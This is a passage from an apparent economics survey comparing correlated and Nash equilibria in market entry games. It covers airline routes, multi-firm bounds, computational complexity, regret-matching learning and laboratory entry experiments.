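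Milgrom and Roberts warn that their bounds can be too wide to help, and here they are as wide as possible. The theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of a change. They show that if a policy makes higher actions more attractive, the highest and lowest equilibria either stay the same or rise. For example, the earlier subsidy for airline 1 leaves the range for its entry at 0 to 1 if the subsidy is half a million dollars, and raises the bottom of the range to 1 if it is more than $1 million. No subsidy for airline 1 can lower either end of the range under correlated equilibrium or pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

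This claim concerns only the ends of the range, so it doesn't imply that the subsidy will help airline 1. The actual outcome could move the other way within the range, as it did in the mixed equilibrium, where the subsidy halved the chance that airline 1 had the route to itself.

### Averaging over many routes

For a single route, a small error in estimating profits can change the prediction completely. If m₂ = d₂ = 1, the largest probability of an empty route rises towards 1/2 as m₁ falls towards 0. But if m₁ drops below 0, airline 1 never enters, airline 2 always does, and the probability is 0. Kline and Tamer point out that the set of Nash equilibria also changes abruptly at the borders between regions.

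These jumps matter less across many routes, because few routes lie right at a border. Kline and Tamer find the highest and lowest values that the solution concept allows for each possible combination of profits, then average the highest values and the lowest values separately over the distribution of profits. An economist can do this for the probability of an empty route, the expected number of airlines or their combined profit.

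The averages for the two concepts must be close if few routes are in the multiplicity region, because both concepts give the same outcome on every route outside it. On a route inside the region, the probabilities they allow for an outcome can differ by at most 1. So, averaged over all routes, the highest probability of any outcome under correlated equilibrium exceeds the highest under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium by no more than the share of routes in the region. The same limit applies to the gap between the lowest probabilities.

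Suppose airline i earns εᵢ if it flies a route alone and εᵢ − δ if it has a rival. Across routes, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so δ measures the competitive effect in standard deviations of profit. A route is in the multiplicity region if both draws are between 0 and δ, which happens with probability (Φ(δ) − 1/2)², where Φ(δ) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below δ.

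| Competitive effect δ | Routes in the region | Empty routes: pure equilibria | Empty routes: all Nash equilibria, at most | Empty routes: correlated, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 25% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 25% | 28.4% | 28.9% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 25% | 34.3% | 35.1% |

Under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a quarter of the routes are empty whatever δ is, because neither airline could make money on them even alone. Correlated equilibrium raises the share of empty routes by about one percentage point when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 2. These increases are well below the share of routes in the region, because a route there usually cannot be empty all the time under a correlated equilibrium.

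Assuming that profits are spread evenly over the region gives a rough estimate of the proportion. Then xᵢ = dᵢ/δ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest probability of an empty route is x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂). Its average is the sum of 1/(n(n + 1))² over all positive whole numbers n, which is π²/3 − 3, or about 0.29. The average for the mixed equilibrium is 1/4. With δ = 0.5, the normal distribution is almost flat over the region, so the extra share of empty routes is close to 0.29 × 3.7%, or about one percentage point. For larger δ, low profits are more common than high ones within the region, which makes empty routes more likely.

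By contrast, with δ = 1, the probability that airline 1 enters is between about 33% and 45% under both concepts. Assuming pure strategies therefore does not narrow this range, which spans the full 11.7 percentage points.

A gap of a few percentage points can still be large relative to the share of routes with two airlines. When δ = 2, both airlines can make money together on only 0.05% of routes, so pure-strategy Nash equilibrium predicts two airlines on only those routes. Correlated equilibrium allows two airlines on up to about 4%. An economist who observed two airlines on 3% of such routes would have to reject pure-strategy Nash equilibrium or conclude that the competitive effect was smaller than 2.

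The example also assumes that the two airlines' profits are independent, which the earlier airline and fast-food estimates contradict. If ε₁ and ε₂ are always equal and δ = 1, the multiplicity region contains 34% of the routes instead of 11.7%. Pure-strategy Nash equilibrium then predicts that 50% of the routes are empty, while correlated equilibrium allows up to about 64%. The gap grows from four percentage points to 14, although each airline's own profits have the same distribution as before.

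## How far the predictions can differ with three or more firms

With three or more potential entrants, private signals can raise the firms' combined profit above what any Nash equilibrium gives, which they cannot do for two airlines considering a route with room for only one. They can also produce outcomes that independent choices almost never would, such as nobody entering a market with room for eleven firms. But if each extra entrant lowers profits by the same amount, the average number of entrants stays within one firm of the pure-strategy prediction, however many firms there are.

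### Counting entrants instead of listing profiles

A correlated equilibrium assigns a probability to each of the 2ᴷ action profiles of K firms. With 26 firms, the largest number of potential entrants on any route in Berry's data, that is about 67 million probabilities. If the firms are identical and we only want to predict how many enter, K + 1 probabilities are enough. These are pₖ for k from 0 to K, where pₖ is the probability that exactly k firms enter.

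When k firms enter, each of them earns π(k), and each of the K − k others would have earned π(k + 1) by joining them. Adding up all the firms' obedience constraints for "enter", and then all those for "stay out", gives

Σ k pₖ π(k) ≥ 0 and Σ (K − k) pₖ π(k + 1) ≤ 0.

The first inequality means that the industry does not lose money on average. The second means that the firms that stay out would not, taken together, gain by entering.

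Every correlated equilibrium satisfies both inequalities. Conversely, any distribution of the number of entrants that satisfies them can arise in a correlated equilibrium. A mediator can draw k from that distribution and then choose k firms at random. All firms are then in the same position, so each firm's constraint is the total constraint divided by K, and it holds whenever the total does.

Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues (2014), in *The Price of Mediation*, use the same step for drivers choosing between roads. Shuffling the players' names turns any correlated equilibrium into another one with the same total cost. But it loses information about how often each firm enters, because afterwards every firm enters equally often, even if firm 1 always entered in the original equilibrium.

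### Three firms in a market with room for two

Take the earlier example with π(1) = 3, π(2) = 1 and π(3) = −1. The two inequalities become

3p₁ + 2p₂ ≥ 3p₃ and 9p₀ + 2p₁ ≤ p₂.

Besides the three pure equilibria and the mixed one described earlier, this game has three Nash equilibria in which one firm enters for certain and the other two each enter with probability 1/2. The table compares what each solution concept allows.

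| | Pure equilibria | All Nash equilibria, any selection rule | Correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of no entrants | 0 | 0 to 1/64 | 0 to 1/10 |
| Probability of one entrant | 0 | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Probability of two entrants | 1 | 27/64 to 1 | 3/8 to 1 |
| Probability of three entrants | 0 | 0 to 27/64 | 0 to 7/16 |
| Expected number of entrants | 2 | 2 to 9/4 | 5/3 to 12/5 |
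| Expected industry profit | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 7/3 |

As with the two airlines, mixed strategies account for most of the increase in how often all three firms can enter. They allow this up to 42% of the time, and adding private signals raises the limit only to 44%. Signals matter much more for an empty market, where they raise the limit from under 2% to 10%. In the lottery that reaches 10%, no firm enters a tenth of the time and two firms enter otherwise. A firm told to stay out thinks it three times as likely that both rivals have entered as that neither has. If it entered, it would lose 1 in the first case and earn 3 in the second, so on average it would gain nothing by ignoring the signal.

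The last row has no counterpart with two airlines. The industry would earn the most, 3, with one firm in the market, but a monopoly is not an equilibrium because a second firm would enter. Suppose the mediator lets in one firm a third of the time and two firms the rest of the time. A firm told to stay out is then equally likely to face one rival or two. It would earn 1 by joining one rival and lose 1 by joining two, so it stays out. The industry earns 3 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, or 7/3 on average. The mediator must keep the number of entrants secret, because if the two excluded firms knew that only one firm had entered, either would want to join it.

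The same method works in other markets. In a pure equilibrium with n* entrants, a firm that stays out would strictly lose by entering, so the mediator can occasionally let in one firm fewer without making it profitable for the others to enter. This raises profits if the industry earns more with n* − 1 firms than with n*. If the market has room for only one firm, letting in one fewer leaves it empty, and the industry earns nothing. The gain therefore requires room for at least two firms and at least one more potential entrant. Customers are worse off in the example, since they face a monopolist a third of the time and never have more than two firms to choose from.

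### How far the average can move

Suppose that profit falls in a straight line, π(k) = A − k, where A is between 1 and K. The number of entrants in a pure equilibrium is then A rounded down to a whole number. Let μ be the average number of entrants in a correlated equilibrium and v its variance. Since the average of k² is μ² + v, the two inequalities rearrange to

v ≤ μ(A − μ) and v ≤ (K − μ)(μ − A + 1).

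Because a variance cannot be negative, the first inequality implies that μ is at most A, and the second then implies that μ is at least A − 1. The pure-strategy prediction is in the same interval, so the two predictions can never differ by more than one firm.

The three-firm example fits this pattern because its profits are twice 2.5 − k. The average number of entrants must be between 1.5 and 2.5. The exact range, 5/3 to 12/5, is narrower because the number of entrants in each market is a whole number, so an average of 1.5, for instance, requires some variance.

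The first inequality also limits how much the number of entrants can vary. When A is at least 2, its right-hand side is largest at μ = A − 1, so the variance is at most A − 1. Using both inequalities gives a tighter bound. Their right-hand sides are equal at μ = K(A − 1)/(K − 1), the average number of entrants in the mixed equilibrium where all firms enter with the same probability. At that point, both equal the variance of that equilibrium. If A is between 2 and K − 1, the smaller of the two right-hand sides is largest there, so no correlated equilibrium has a larger variance than the mixed equilibrium.

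A larger example has 26 potential entrants and A = 11.5. In every pure equilibrium exactly 11 firms enter. Any correlated equilibrium has between 10.5 and 11.5 entrants on average. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 0.42, and the number of entrants has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so usually between 6 and 16 firms enter.

Another correlated equilibrium is a lottery in which nobody enters 4.9% of the time, 11 firms enter 49.6% of the time, and 12 firms enter 45.5% of the time. The number of entrants has the same average and variance as in the mixed equilibrium. A firm told to stay out has about an 8% chance of facing an empty market, where entering would earn it 10.5. In the other 92% of cases, entering would lose it 0.5 or 1.5. On average, these gains and losses cancel out, so the firm is willing to stay out. In the mixed equilibrium, where the 26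 firms randomise independently, the market is empty less than once in a million times.

So an economist who wants to predict the average number of firms across many similar markets can use either solution concept here and be off by at most one firm. The choice matters more for predicting how often a town will have no service at all, because this never happens in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium but can happen up to about 5% of the time in a correlated equilibrium.

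### Profits that do not fall in a straight line

The argument about the average can also work when profits are not linear. Suppose the entrants divide a fixed total variable profit of A equally and each pays a fixed cost of 1, so that π(k) = A/k − 1. The industry's profit is then A − k whenever anyone enters, so the first inequality again gives an average of at most A. In the second inequality, (K − k)π(k + 1) is convex in k, so its value at the average μ is no higher than its average value. The second inequality therefore again requires μ to be at least A − 1.

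This case is fairly realistic once a market has some competition. For instance, Bresnahan and Reiss's estimates for a fourth doctor are close to what we would expect if doctors simply divided the patients.

The bound fails if the first competitor destroys most of the profit and later ones do little further damage. Suppose ten firms consider a market where a single entrant earns 9, but if k firms enter and k is 2 or more, each loses k/10. Every pure equilibrium has one entrant. A correlated equilibrium can have one entrant with probability 10/19 and all ten with probability 9/19, for an average of about 5.3 entrants. A firm told to enter has a 9/10 chance of losing 1 alongside the other nine and a 1/10 chance of earning 9 alone, so it breaks even on average and can't gain by staying out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with probability of about 30%, for an average of about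 3 entrants.

An economist can check for this problem before choosing a solution concept, because it depends on the profit function, not on signals. The upper bound on the average holds if each additional firm reduces the industry's total profit by at least as much as the one before. The ten-firm example does not meet this condition, because the second firm reduces total profit by 9.4 and the third by only 0.5.

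### The ring again

With three firms arranged in a ring, the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, so there is no prediction to compare with that of correlated equilibrium. The correlated equilibrium prediction is easiest to see if we ignore the small effect that each firm had on the next firm around the ring. A firm that enters then earns 1 if the next firm stays out and −1 if the next firm enters.

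These firms are not interchangeable, since it matters to firm 1 whether its rival is firm 2 or firm 3. But rotating the ring leaves the game unchanged, and any single firm, or any pair, can be rotated into any other. We can therefore still work with the four probabilities p₀ to p₃. (With more firms this would fail, because neighbours and non-neighbours make different kinds of pair.)

When exactly two firms enter, one of them earns 1 and the other loses 1. These cancel in the "enter" constraint, leaving only the cases with one entrant and three. The "stay out" constraint simplifies in the same way:

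3p₃ ≤ p₁ and 3p₀ ≤ p₂.

A lottery that always picks exactly one firm at random satisfies both conditions, as does one that always picks two. In a correlated equilibrium, the expected number of entrants can be anything from 1 to 2, the market is empty at most 1/4 of the time, and all three firms enter at most 1/4 of the time. In the only Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2, which gives 1.5 entrants on average and an empty market 1/8 of the time.

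Restoring the small effect, so that each firm loses another 0.5 when the previous firm enters, changes these numbers but not the overall conclusion. The expected number of entrants is then between 6/7 and 5/3, and the market is empty at most 28% of the time. Always picking two firms at random to enter is no longer a correlated equilibrium, because a firm told to enter would lose 0.25 on average.

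The ring is one example of what Kline and Tamer note more generally, that games in which one player's action discourages the others often lack a pure equilibrium. An economist who insists on pure strategies therefore restricts how firms can affect each other, possibly without meaning to. Correlated equilibrium avoids that restriction, but in the ring its forecast of the number of entrants spans a range of one whole firm.

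### When correlated equilibrium gives a single answer

For identical firms, the two concepts predict the same number of entrants only if every firm enters or none does. Otherwise both inequalities hold strictly at the pure equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium can always put a small probability on other numbers of entrants.

In *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997), Neyman proved that a game has only one correlated equilibrium if it has a smooth, dome-shaped potential with a single peak and the players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. A potential is a score like the one used earlier to find pure equilibria. For identical firms, it is π(1) + π(2) + … + π(k) when k firms enter, so in the three-firm example it is 0, 3, 4 and 3 for zero to three entrants. A set is convex if anything between two available choices is also available.

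Entry games fail the last requirement because a firm must either enter or stay out. The sequence 0, 3, 4, 3 has a single peak, at two entrants, but three different pairs of firms reach it, and no series of small changes leads from one pair to another.

Unlike firms deciding whether to enter, firms that have already entered can usually make small changes. Harks and von Falkenhausen (2018), in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, study firms that choose how much to sell in several markets, where prices fall linearly with the quantity sold and each extra unit costs at least as much to produce as the one before. The mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of their model are essentially unique. The model takes as given which firms have access to which markets. If a firm could avoid a fixed cost by selling nothing, its first unit would cost far more than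 its second, which would violate the assumption about costs. The fixed cost that limits the number of airlines on a route therefore also makes it possible for private signals to affect what firms do. In this model, once two airlines are committed to a route, such signals should not affect how many seats they offer.

Some entry games have a unique correlated equilibrium. With two firms, this happens only when one of them has a dominated action, but with three it can happen even when no firm has one. Suppose a supermarket and two corner shops are considering entering the same town.

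| | Alone | With one shop | With the supermarket | With both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supermarket's profit** | 4 | 2 | – | −1 |
| **Each shop's profit** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The supermarket would stay out if both shops entered, and a shop would enter an empty town, so no action is dominated. Yet the only correlated equilibrium has the supermarket entering alone. The proof uses what the supermarket could gain by disobeying "stay out" and what each shop could gain by disobeying "enter", with the other firms' actions held fixed.

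| Who enters | Supermarket's gain from entering instead | Shops' total gain from staying out instead | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | – | 4 |
| One shop | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Both shops | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Supermarket and one shop | – | 1 | 1 |
| All three | – | 4 | 4 |

In a correlated equilibrium, none of these firms gains on average by disobeying, so the average of the last column cannot be above zero. Every entry in it is positive, so none of the five rows can occur, and the only remaining outcome is that the supermarket enters alone.

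Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that this holds generally. If a game has a unique coarse correlated equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, the players' gains can be weighted so that their sum is positive in every other outcome. In entry games, coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria are the same, so the result covers both. The shops in this example hurt each other too much to jointly keep the supermarket out.

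They also show that if a unique coarse correlated equilibrium involves randomising, exactly two players randomise, and one wants to match the other while the other wants to avoid a match. Two competing entrants never have these opposed aims, because each wants to do the opposite of the other. An entry game without a pure equilibrium therefore always has many correlated equilibria.

### How much better or worse the firms can do

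Computer scientists have measured the gap between correlated and Nash equilibria in congestion games, where each player picks a facility, such as a road, and the payoff depends only on how many others pick the same one. An entry game with identical firms is a congestion game with two facilities, the market and an outside option whose payoff is the same however many firms choose it.

In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008) study the ratio of the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium to the highest in any Nash equilibrium. They consider only nonnegative payoffs, because otherwise the ratio has little meaning. With two players, correlation does not raise the highest total payoff, however many facilities there are, as long as an extra user never raises the payoff from a facility. This extends the earlier finding for two airlines to two firms choosing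 among several routes.

With three or more players and two facilities whose payoffs fall linearly or stay constant as more players use them, the ratio of the best correlated equilibrium total to the best Nash equilibrium total is provably at most about 1.618. The largest ratio found in this class was 9/8, in a game where three players choose between two facilities. The first pays each user 24, 12 or 0 when it has one, two or three users, and the second always pays each user 8. The best Nash equilibrium gives a total of 32. A correlated equilibrium that assigns one or two players to the first facility with equal probability gives an expected total of 36, and a binding agreement could reach 40.

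Subtracting the 8 that each player can always get turns this into an entry game with π(1) = 16, π(2) = 4 and π(3) = −8. Industry profit is then 8 in the best Nash equilibrium, 12 in the best correlated equilibrium and 16 under a binding agreement. Private signals thus give the firms half the gain over the best Nash equilibrium that a binding agreement would. The gain from the signals is 50% if we count only the profit from entering and 12.5% if we also count the 8 that each firm can earn elsewhere.

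Ashlagi and colleagues show that if payoffs need not be linear in the number of firms, the ratio has no upper limit, even with three firms and two markets. Suppose three firms must each choose one of two markets. In the first, a lone firm earns 10,000, while two firms earn 4 each and three earn 3.99 each. In the second, a lone firm earns 4.01 and two or more earn nothing. A firm can earn 10,000 only if the other two share the second market, where each would gain by switching to the first.

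Independent firms almost never make that mistake together, and the best Nash equilibrium gives a total of about 12.2. A mediator can arrange for them to make it together about 0.25% of the time. The rest of the time, it sends just one firm to the second market, so a firm told "second market" is almost certainly alone there and obeys. The average total is then about 37. Making the jackpot larger and the other differences smaller in the right proportion raises the ratio of the mediator's total to the best Nash total without limit. However, these firms are choosing between two markets, neither of which is a safe outside option.

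The comparison between the worst correlated equilibrium and the worst Nash equilibrium also depends on the shape of the payoffs. Bradonjić and colleagues study players who must each pick a facility and whose costs rise with crowding. If costs rise linearly, the worst correlated equilibrium is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium, however many players and facilities there are. If costs rise at a decreasing rate, the worst correlated equilibrium can be worse, but by at most a factor of four. If they rise at an increasing rate, the factor can grow exponentially with the number of players.

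In their example of exponential growth, each player loses 1 if all of them choose the same facility and nothing otherwise. With six players and ten facilities, the worst Nash equilibrium has everyone choosing at random, so all six collide once in 100,000 tries. A mediator can make them collide once in 61 tries. The other 60 times, it sends one player to a random facility and the other five to another. A player who disobeys might be the one sent alone and accidentally join the other five, and this risk is just large enough to deter disobedience.

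In an entry game with identical firms, private signals cannot push total profit below its level in the worst Nash equilibrium, whatever the shape of the profit function. A firm can always stay out and earn 0, so no correlated equilibrium gives it less than that on average. If a single firm would make money but all K together would lose money, the symmetric mixed equilibrium already gives every firm exactly 0. Private signals can still make customers find an empty market more often, as in the example with 26 firms.

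### Computing the range with many firms

In its basic form, the linear program that gives the highest or lowest value of a forecast has one unknown for each of the 2ᴷ profiles. This number is manageable with six airlines (64 profiles) but a serious obstacle with 26, especially if the calculation has to be repeated for every route and every set of profit parameters.

*Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) studies games with a compact description, such as a formula for profits instead of a table with an entry for every profile. For a wide range of these games, it gives a method for finding one correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, so the computing time does not grow exponentially as players are added. Others later found that this method can fail to find an exact equilibrium, and *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium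 in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2013) corrected the problem.

A forecaster needs to know the range of correlated equilibria, so finding just one is of little use. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best one is NP-hard in most of the classes of games they considered, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game in such a class. *Finding any nontrivial coarse correlated equilibrium is hard* proves that, in compactly described games, it is NP-hard to find even a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one.

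Whether an entry model avoids this problem depends on the same assumption that made the number of entrants unique. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time method for the best equilibrium in anonymous games, where players may have different payoff functions but each cares only about how many others choose each action. Berry's model is an anonymous game. For identical firms, the problem reduces further to the K + 1 probabilities and two inequalities used above.

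If each pair of firms has its own competitive effect, and a firm's profit is what it would earn alone minus the sum of these effects, the game is a polymatrix game. Von Stengel observed that maximising total payoff over the correlated equilibria of such games is NP-hard. An economist who wants Southwest and United to have different effects on Delta must therefore keep the number of potential entrants small or accept an approximation.

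Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also treat computational difficulty as evidence about behaviour, quoting the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." The remark applies to finding some equilibrium, which is easy for correlated equilibrium. Computing the most extreme one is difficult, but firms do not need to find it. This difficulty therefore limits what economists can forecast, but it is little evidence of whether firms could end up in a correlated equilibrium.

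## What players learn to do in repeated entry games

Firms that face the same entry game many times can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator or a common prior. If each firm tends to switch away from actions it regrets, the long-run frequencies of the outcomes come to satisfy the obedience constraints. When competitive effects are equal, several simple learning rules lead firms to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. In laboratory entry games, the number of entrants quickly gets close to the equilibrium number, but individuals take much longer to settle into always entering or always staying out.

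### Regret

Suppose two airlines decide every quarter whether to fly a route with room for only one of them. An airline's regret for entering is the extra profit it would have made by staying out every time it entered, if its rival's choices had stayed the same. We average this over all quarters so far and count a negative average as 0. Regret for staying out is defined the same way.

Let f₁₁ be the share of quarters in which both airlines entered, f₁₀ the share in which only airline 1 did, f₀₁ the share in which only airline 2 did, and f₀₀ the share in which neither did. Airline 1's regrets are then

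for entering: f₁₁d₁ − f₁₀m₁, or 0 if this is negative;

for staying out: f₀₀m₁ − f₀₁d₁, or 0 if this is negative.

These expressions come from the obedience constraints, with observed frequencies replacing a mediator's probabilities. The frequencies form a correlated equilibrium exactly when neither airline has any regret.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, turned this into a rule called regret matching. Each player considers only its regret for its last action, switches to another action with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise repeats the last action. The constant of proportionality, 1/μ, is small enough that a player always has some chance of repeating its last action.

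The table shows one way the first four quarters might go when m = d = 1 and μ = 4. With these values, an airline's chance of switching is one-fourth of its regret.

| Quarter | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 1's regret for its last action | Airline 2's regret for its last action | Chance that each switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enters | enters | 1 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 2 | enters | enters | 1 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
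| 3 | enters | stays out | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 and 0 |
| 4 | enters | stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

After two quarters of losses, airline 2 happens to leave first. After the third quarter, airline 1 has lost 1 twice and earned 1 once, so it would have averaged 1/3 more per quarter by never entering. One more profitable quarter removes this regret, and from then on neither airline switches. By the hundredth quarter, both airlines have entered in 2% of quarters and airline 1 has flown alone in the other 98%.

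The chance of repeating an action matters because if each airline switched whenever it had any regret, both would leave after the first quarter, return after the second, and keep alternating forever. The route would have two airlines half the time and none the other half, which is not a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell give a similar example in which two players want to match each other's actions.

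### What converges

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, the frequencies of the action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. This holds in every finite game, including the ring of three firms that has no pure equilibrium. A player needs to know its own payoffs and the others' past actions, but not their payoffs. In a follow-up, *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, they modified the rule so that a player needs to know only its own past payoffs.

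Players in these repeated games have no prior, and their choices become correlated because they react to the same history. Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, by contrast, required a common prior, which is hard to defend.

Under the theorem, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria but need not settle at any one point in it. Nor does the theorem imply that the players are following a correlated equilibrium in any particular round. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the frequencies either converge to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium or leave the set again and again. If they stayed inside the set from some date on, no player would have any regret, so no player would switch. The players would then repeat one action profile forever, and that profile would have to be a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

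This means that regret matching can never converge to some correlated equilibria. With m = d = 1, one example is the distribution in which neither airline enters 20% of the time, each enters alone 30% of the time, and both enter 20% of the time, even though it strictly satisfies every correlated equilibrium constraint.

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, had earlier reached the same set through forecasts. A player's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often events occur, so that its rival enters on 30% of the occasions when the player forecasts a 30% chance of entry. If every player's forecasts are calibrated and every player best-responds to them, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra also showed that, in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium can arise from some calibrated forecasts,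 so calibration alone is no reason to expect a Nash equilibrium.

Convergence can be slow. For a close variant of regret matching, Hart and Mas-Colell give an upper bound on expected regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

### Why entry games tend to settle on a pure equilibrium

The theorems above apply to all games, but entry games often have extra structure. When competitive effects are symmetric and add up, firms that move one at a time end up in a pure equilibrium, because every profitable move raises the same score. Monderer and Shapley (1996) called such a score a potential and studied the games that have one.

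Berry's model of airlines with different fixed costs also has a potential. If N airlines enter, the potential is v(1) + v(2) + … + v(N) plus the sum of the entrants' φᵢ. When airline i joins n others, the potential rises by v(n + 1) + φᵢ, which is airline i's profit. A potential exists as long as competitive effects are equal, however else the airlines differ.

The process is also fast when the firms are identical. If 26 firms all enter a market with room for 11, the market reaches a pure equilibrium after 15 of them leave.

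Moving one at a time is an important condition, because if all 26 firms respond at once to a full market, they all leave and then all return. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found that the same problem can occur even when players learn more gradually. In their simplest example, two players each pick one of two identical facilities, at a cost of 1/2 if alone or 1 if they share. Apart from scale, the incentives to switch are the same as in an entry game with m = d.

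Each player has a probability of choosing each facility. After every round, the player multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for the facility with the higher expected cost, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In one version, the factor is (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, where ε sets the speed of learning. Suppose ε is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, which is extremely close to 1, and both players start with a 60% chance of choosing the first facility. Both overreact, so this chance moves to 36%, then 70%, then 24%, and ends up alternating between about 86% and 14%. If the two facilities have different costs, the probabilities can behave chaotically.

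A nearly identical version, with the factor 1 − ε × cost, always converges to a Nash equilibrium in congestion games if both facilities start with positive probability and the factor stays positive. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, had shown that multiplicative weights lead to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games when players learn slowly enough. The failures come from large, simultaneous adjustments, which seem unlikely for firms that need different amounts of time to plan, finance and open a store.

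Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning, one of the simplest models of how people learn. Leaving aside ties, a group that learns this way ends up in a pure equilibrium with probability 1. In this model, each player starts with a propensity to enter and a propensity to stay out, and adds each round's payoff to the propensity for the action they took. Their probability of entering is the propensity to enter divided by the sum of the two.

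Small differences between players grow. If airline 1 is slightly more likely to enter than airline 2, entry is less profitable for airline 2, so it gradually enters less often, which makes entry more attractive for airline 1. Play stays at the mixed equilibrium only if the players remain perfectly balanced. It can move towards the mixed equilibrium for a while before turning away to a pure one, so a short experiment might show the wrong trend.

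The ring has no pure equilibrium, so firms that respond one at a time never settle. As described earlier, they cycle through six outcomes: firm 1, firms 1 and 2, firm 2, firms 2 and 3, firm 3, and firms 3 and 1. If each outcome lasts equally long, a firm earns 1, −1 and 0.5 in the three outcomes where it is in the market, or 1/6 on average. If it instead entered in the three outcomes where it stays out, it would earn −1, −1.5 and 0.5, or −2/3 on average. Both obedience constraints therefore hold, and the long-run frequencies are a correlated equilibrium. Data collected from many such markets at random dates would fit correlated equilibrium even if no firm had ever received a private signal.

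### Experiments with many potential entrants

Experimenters have studied entry games with paid volunteers since the 1990s. In a typical design, a player who stays out gets a fixed payment v, and one who enters gets v + r(c − k), where k is the number of entrants, c is the market's capacity and r is a positive constant. Subtracting v from both payoffs gives the straight-line profit function of the previous section, with c in place of A.

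*Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports on one such experiment, in which players were told a new capacity before each decision. Nash equilibrium described the group's total entry extremely well, but individuals behaved very differently from each other, and practice did not reduce the differences. In *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), Erev and Rapoport kept the capacity fixed for 20 rounds in a game with 12 players. Entry quickly approached the equilibrium level, and did so faster when players had more information.

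Seale and Olson (2001) found in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* that coordination suffered little when players differed from each other or were unsure of the market's capacity.

These results are impressive, since the players could not talk to each other, but they are not evidence for pure-strategy Nash equilibrium over correlated equilibrium. An average number of entrants close to capacity is consistent with both, and with the symmetric mixed equilibrium. For example, with 12 players and a capacity of 5.5, exactly 5 enter in a pure equilibrium, an average of 4.9 enter in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, and an average of between 4.5 and 5.5 enter in any correlated equilibrium.

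The round-to-round variation in the number of entrants is more informative than the average. With fixed payoffs, the number never changes in a pure equilibrium. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium it has a standard deviation of 1.7, which is also the maximum in any correlated equilibrium. An experiment with a stable average but a larger standard deviation would count against all three concepts.

In a pure equilibrium with a fixed capacity, each person either always enters or never does, so individual choices provide another test. Play in the early experiments did not fit this pattern. Duffy and Hopkins describe groups in which some people apparently randomised while others stuck to one action, and they quote a survey by Jack Ochs that found individual behaviour inconsistent with Nash equilibrium in all the market entry experiments to that date.

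The early designs may not have given people a fair chance to sort themselves, though. Twenty rounds is short, and when capacity changes, so does the number of people who should enter. Erev and Rapoport still found that people switched between entering and staying out less often as the game went on. Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000) offered players two markets and found that most came to follow a cutoff rule, entering only if the combined capacity was above some personal threshold. If everyone's threshold is different, such rules can produce the right number of entrants at every capacity, with players always joining in the same order as capacity rises. The players still chose between the two markets at random.

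Duffy and Hopkins therefore ran sessions of 100 rounds with the capacity and payoffs held constant. They compared three levels of information.

| Treatment | What players knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | only their own payoff after each round | some movement towards a pure equilibrium, near the end of the 100 rounds |
| Aggregate | also the payoff formula, and how many entered and what they earned | much the same as with limited information |
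| Full | also what each other player did and earned | sorting into a pure equilibrium relatively quickly |

The learning models tested cannot explain the difference between the last two treatments, because knowing who entered does not change what a player would have earned. A plausible explanation is that people notice who always enters and stop competing with them. Players who see only the total number of entrants cannot tell whether five entrants in every round are the same five people.

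Firms usually see which rivals are in the market, so the treatment with full information most closely resembles a real market. It also provides the strongest support for pure-strategy equilibrium. But that support emerged only after players had repeated an unchanging game many times, and few markets provide those conditions.

### Do people follow recommendations?

Other experiments introduce a mediator, mostly in two-player games and often in Chicken, where daring corresponds to entering. *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work.

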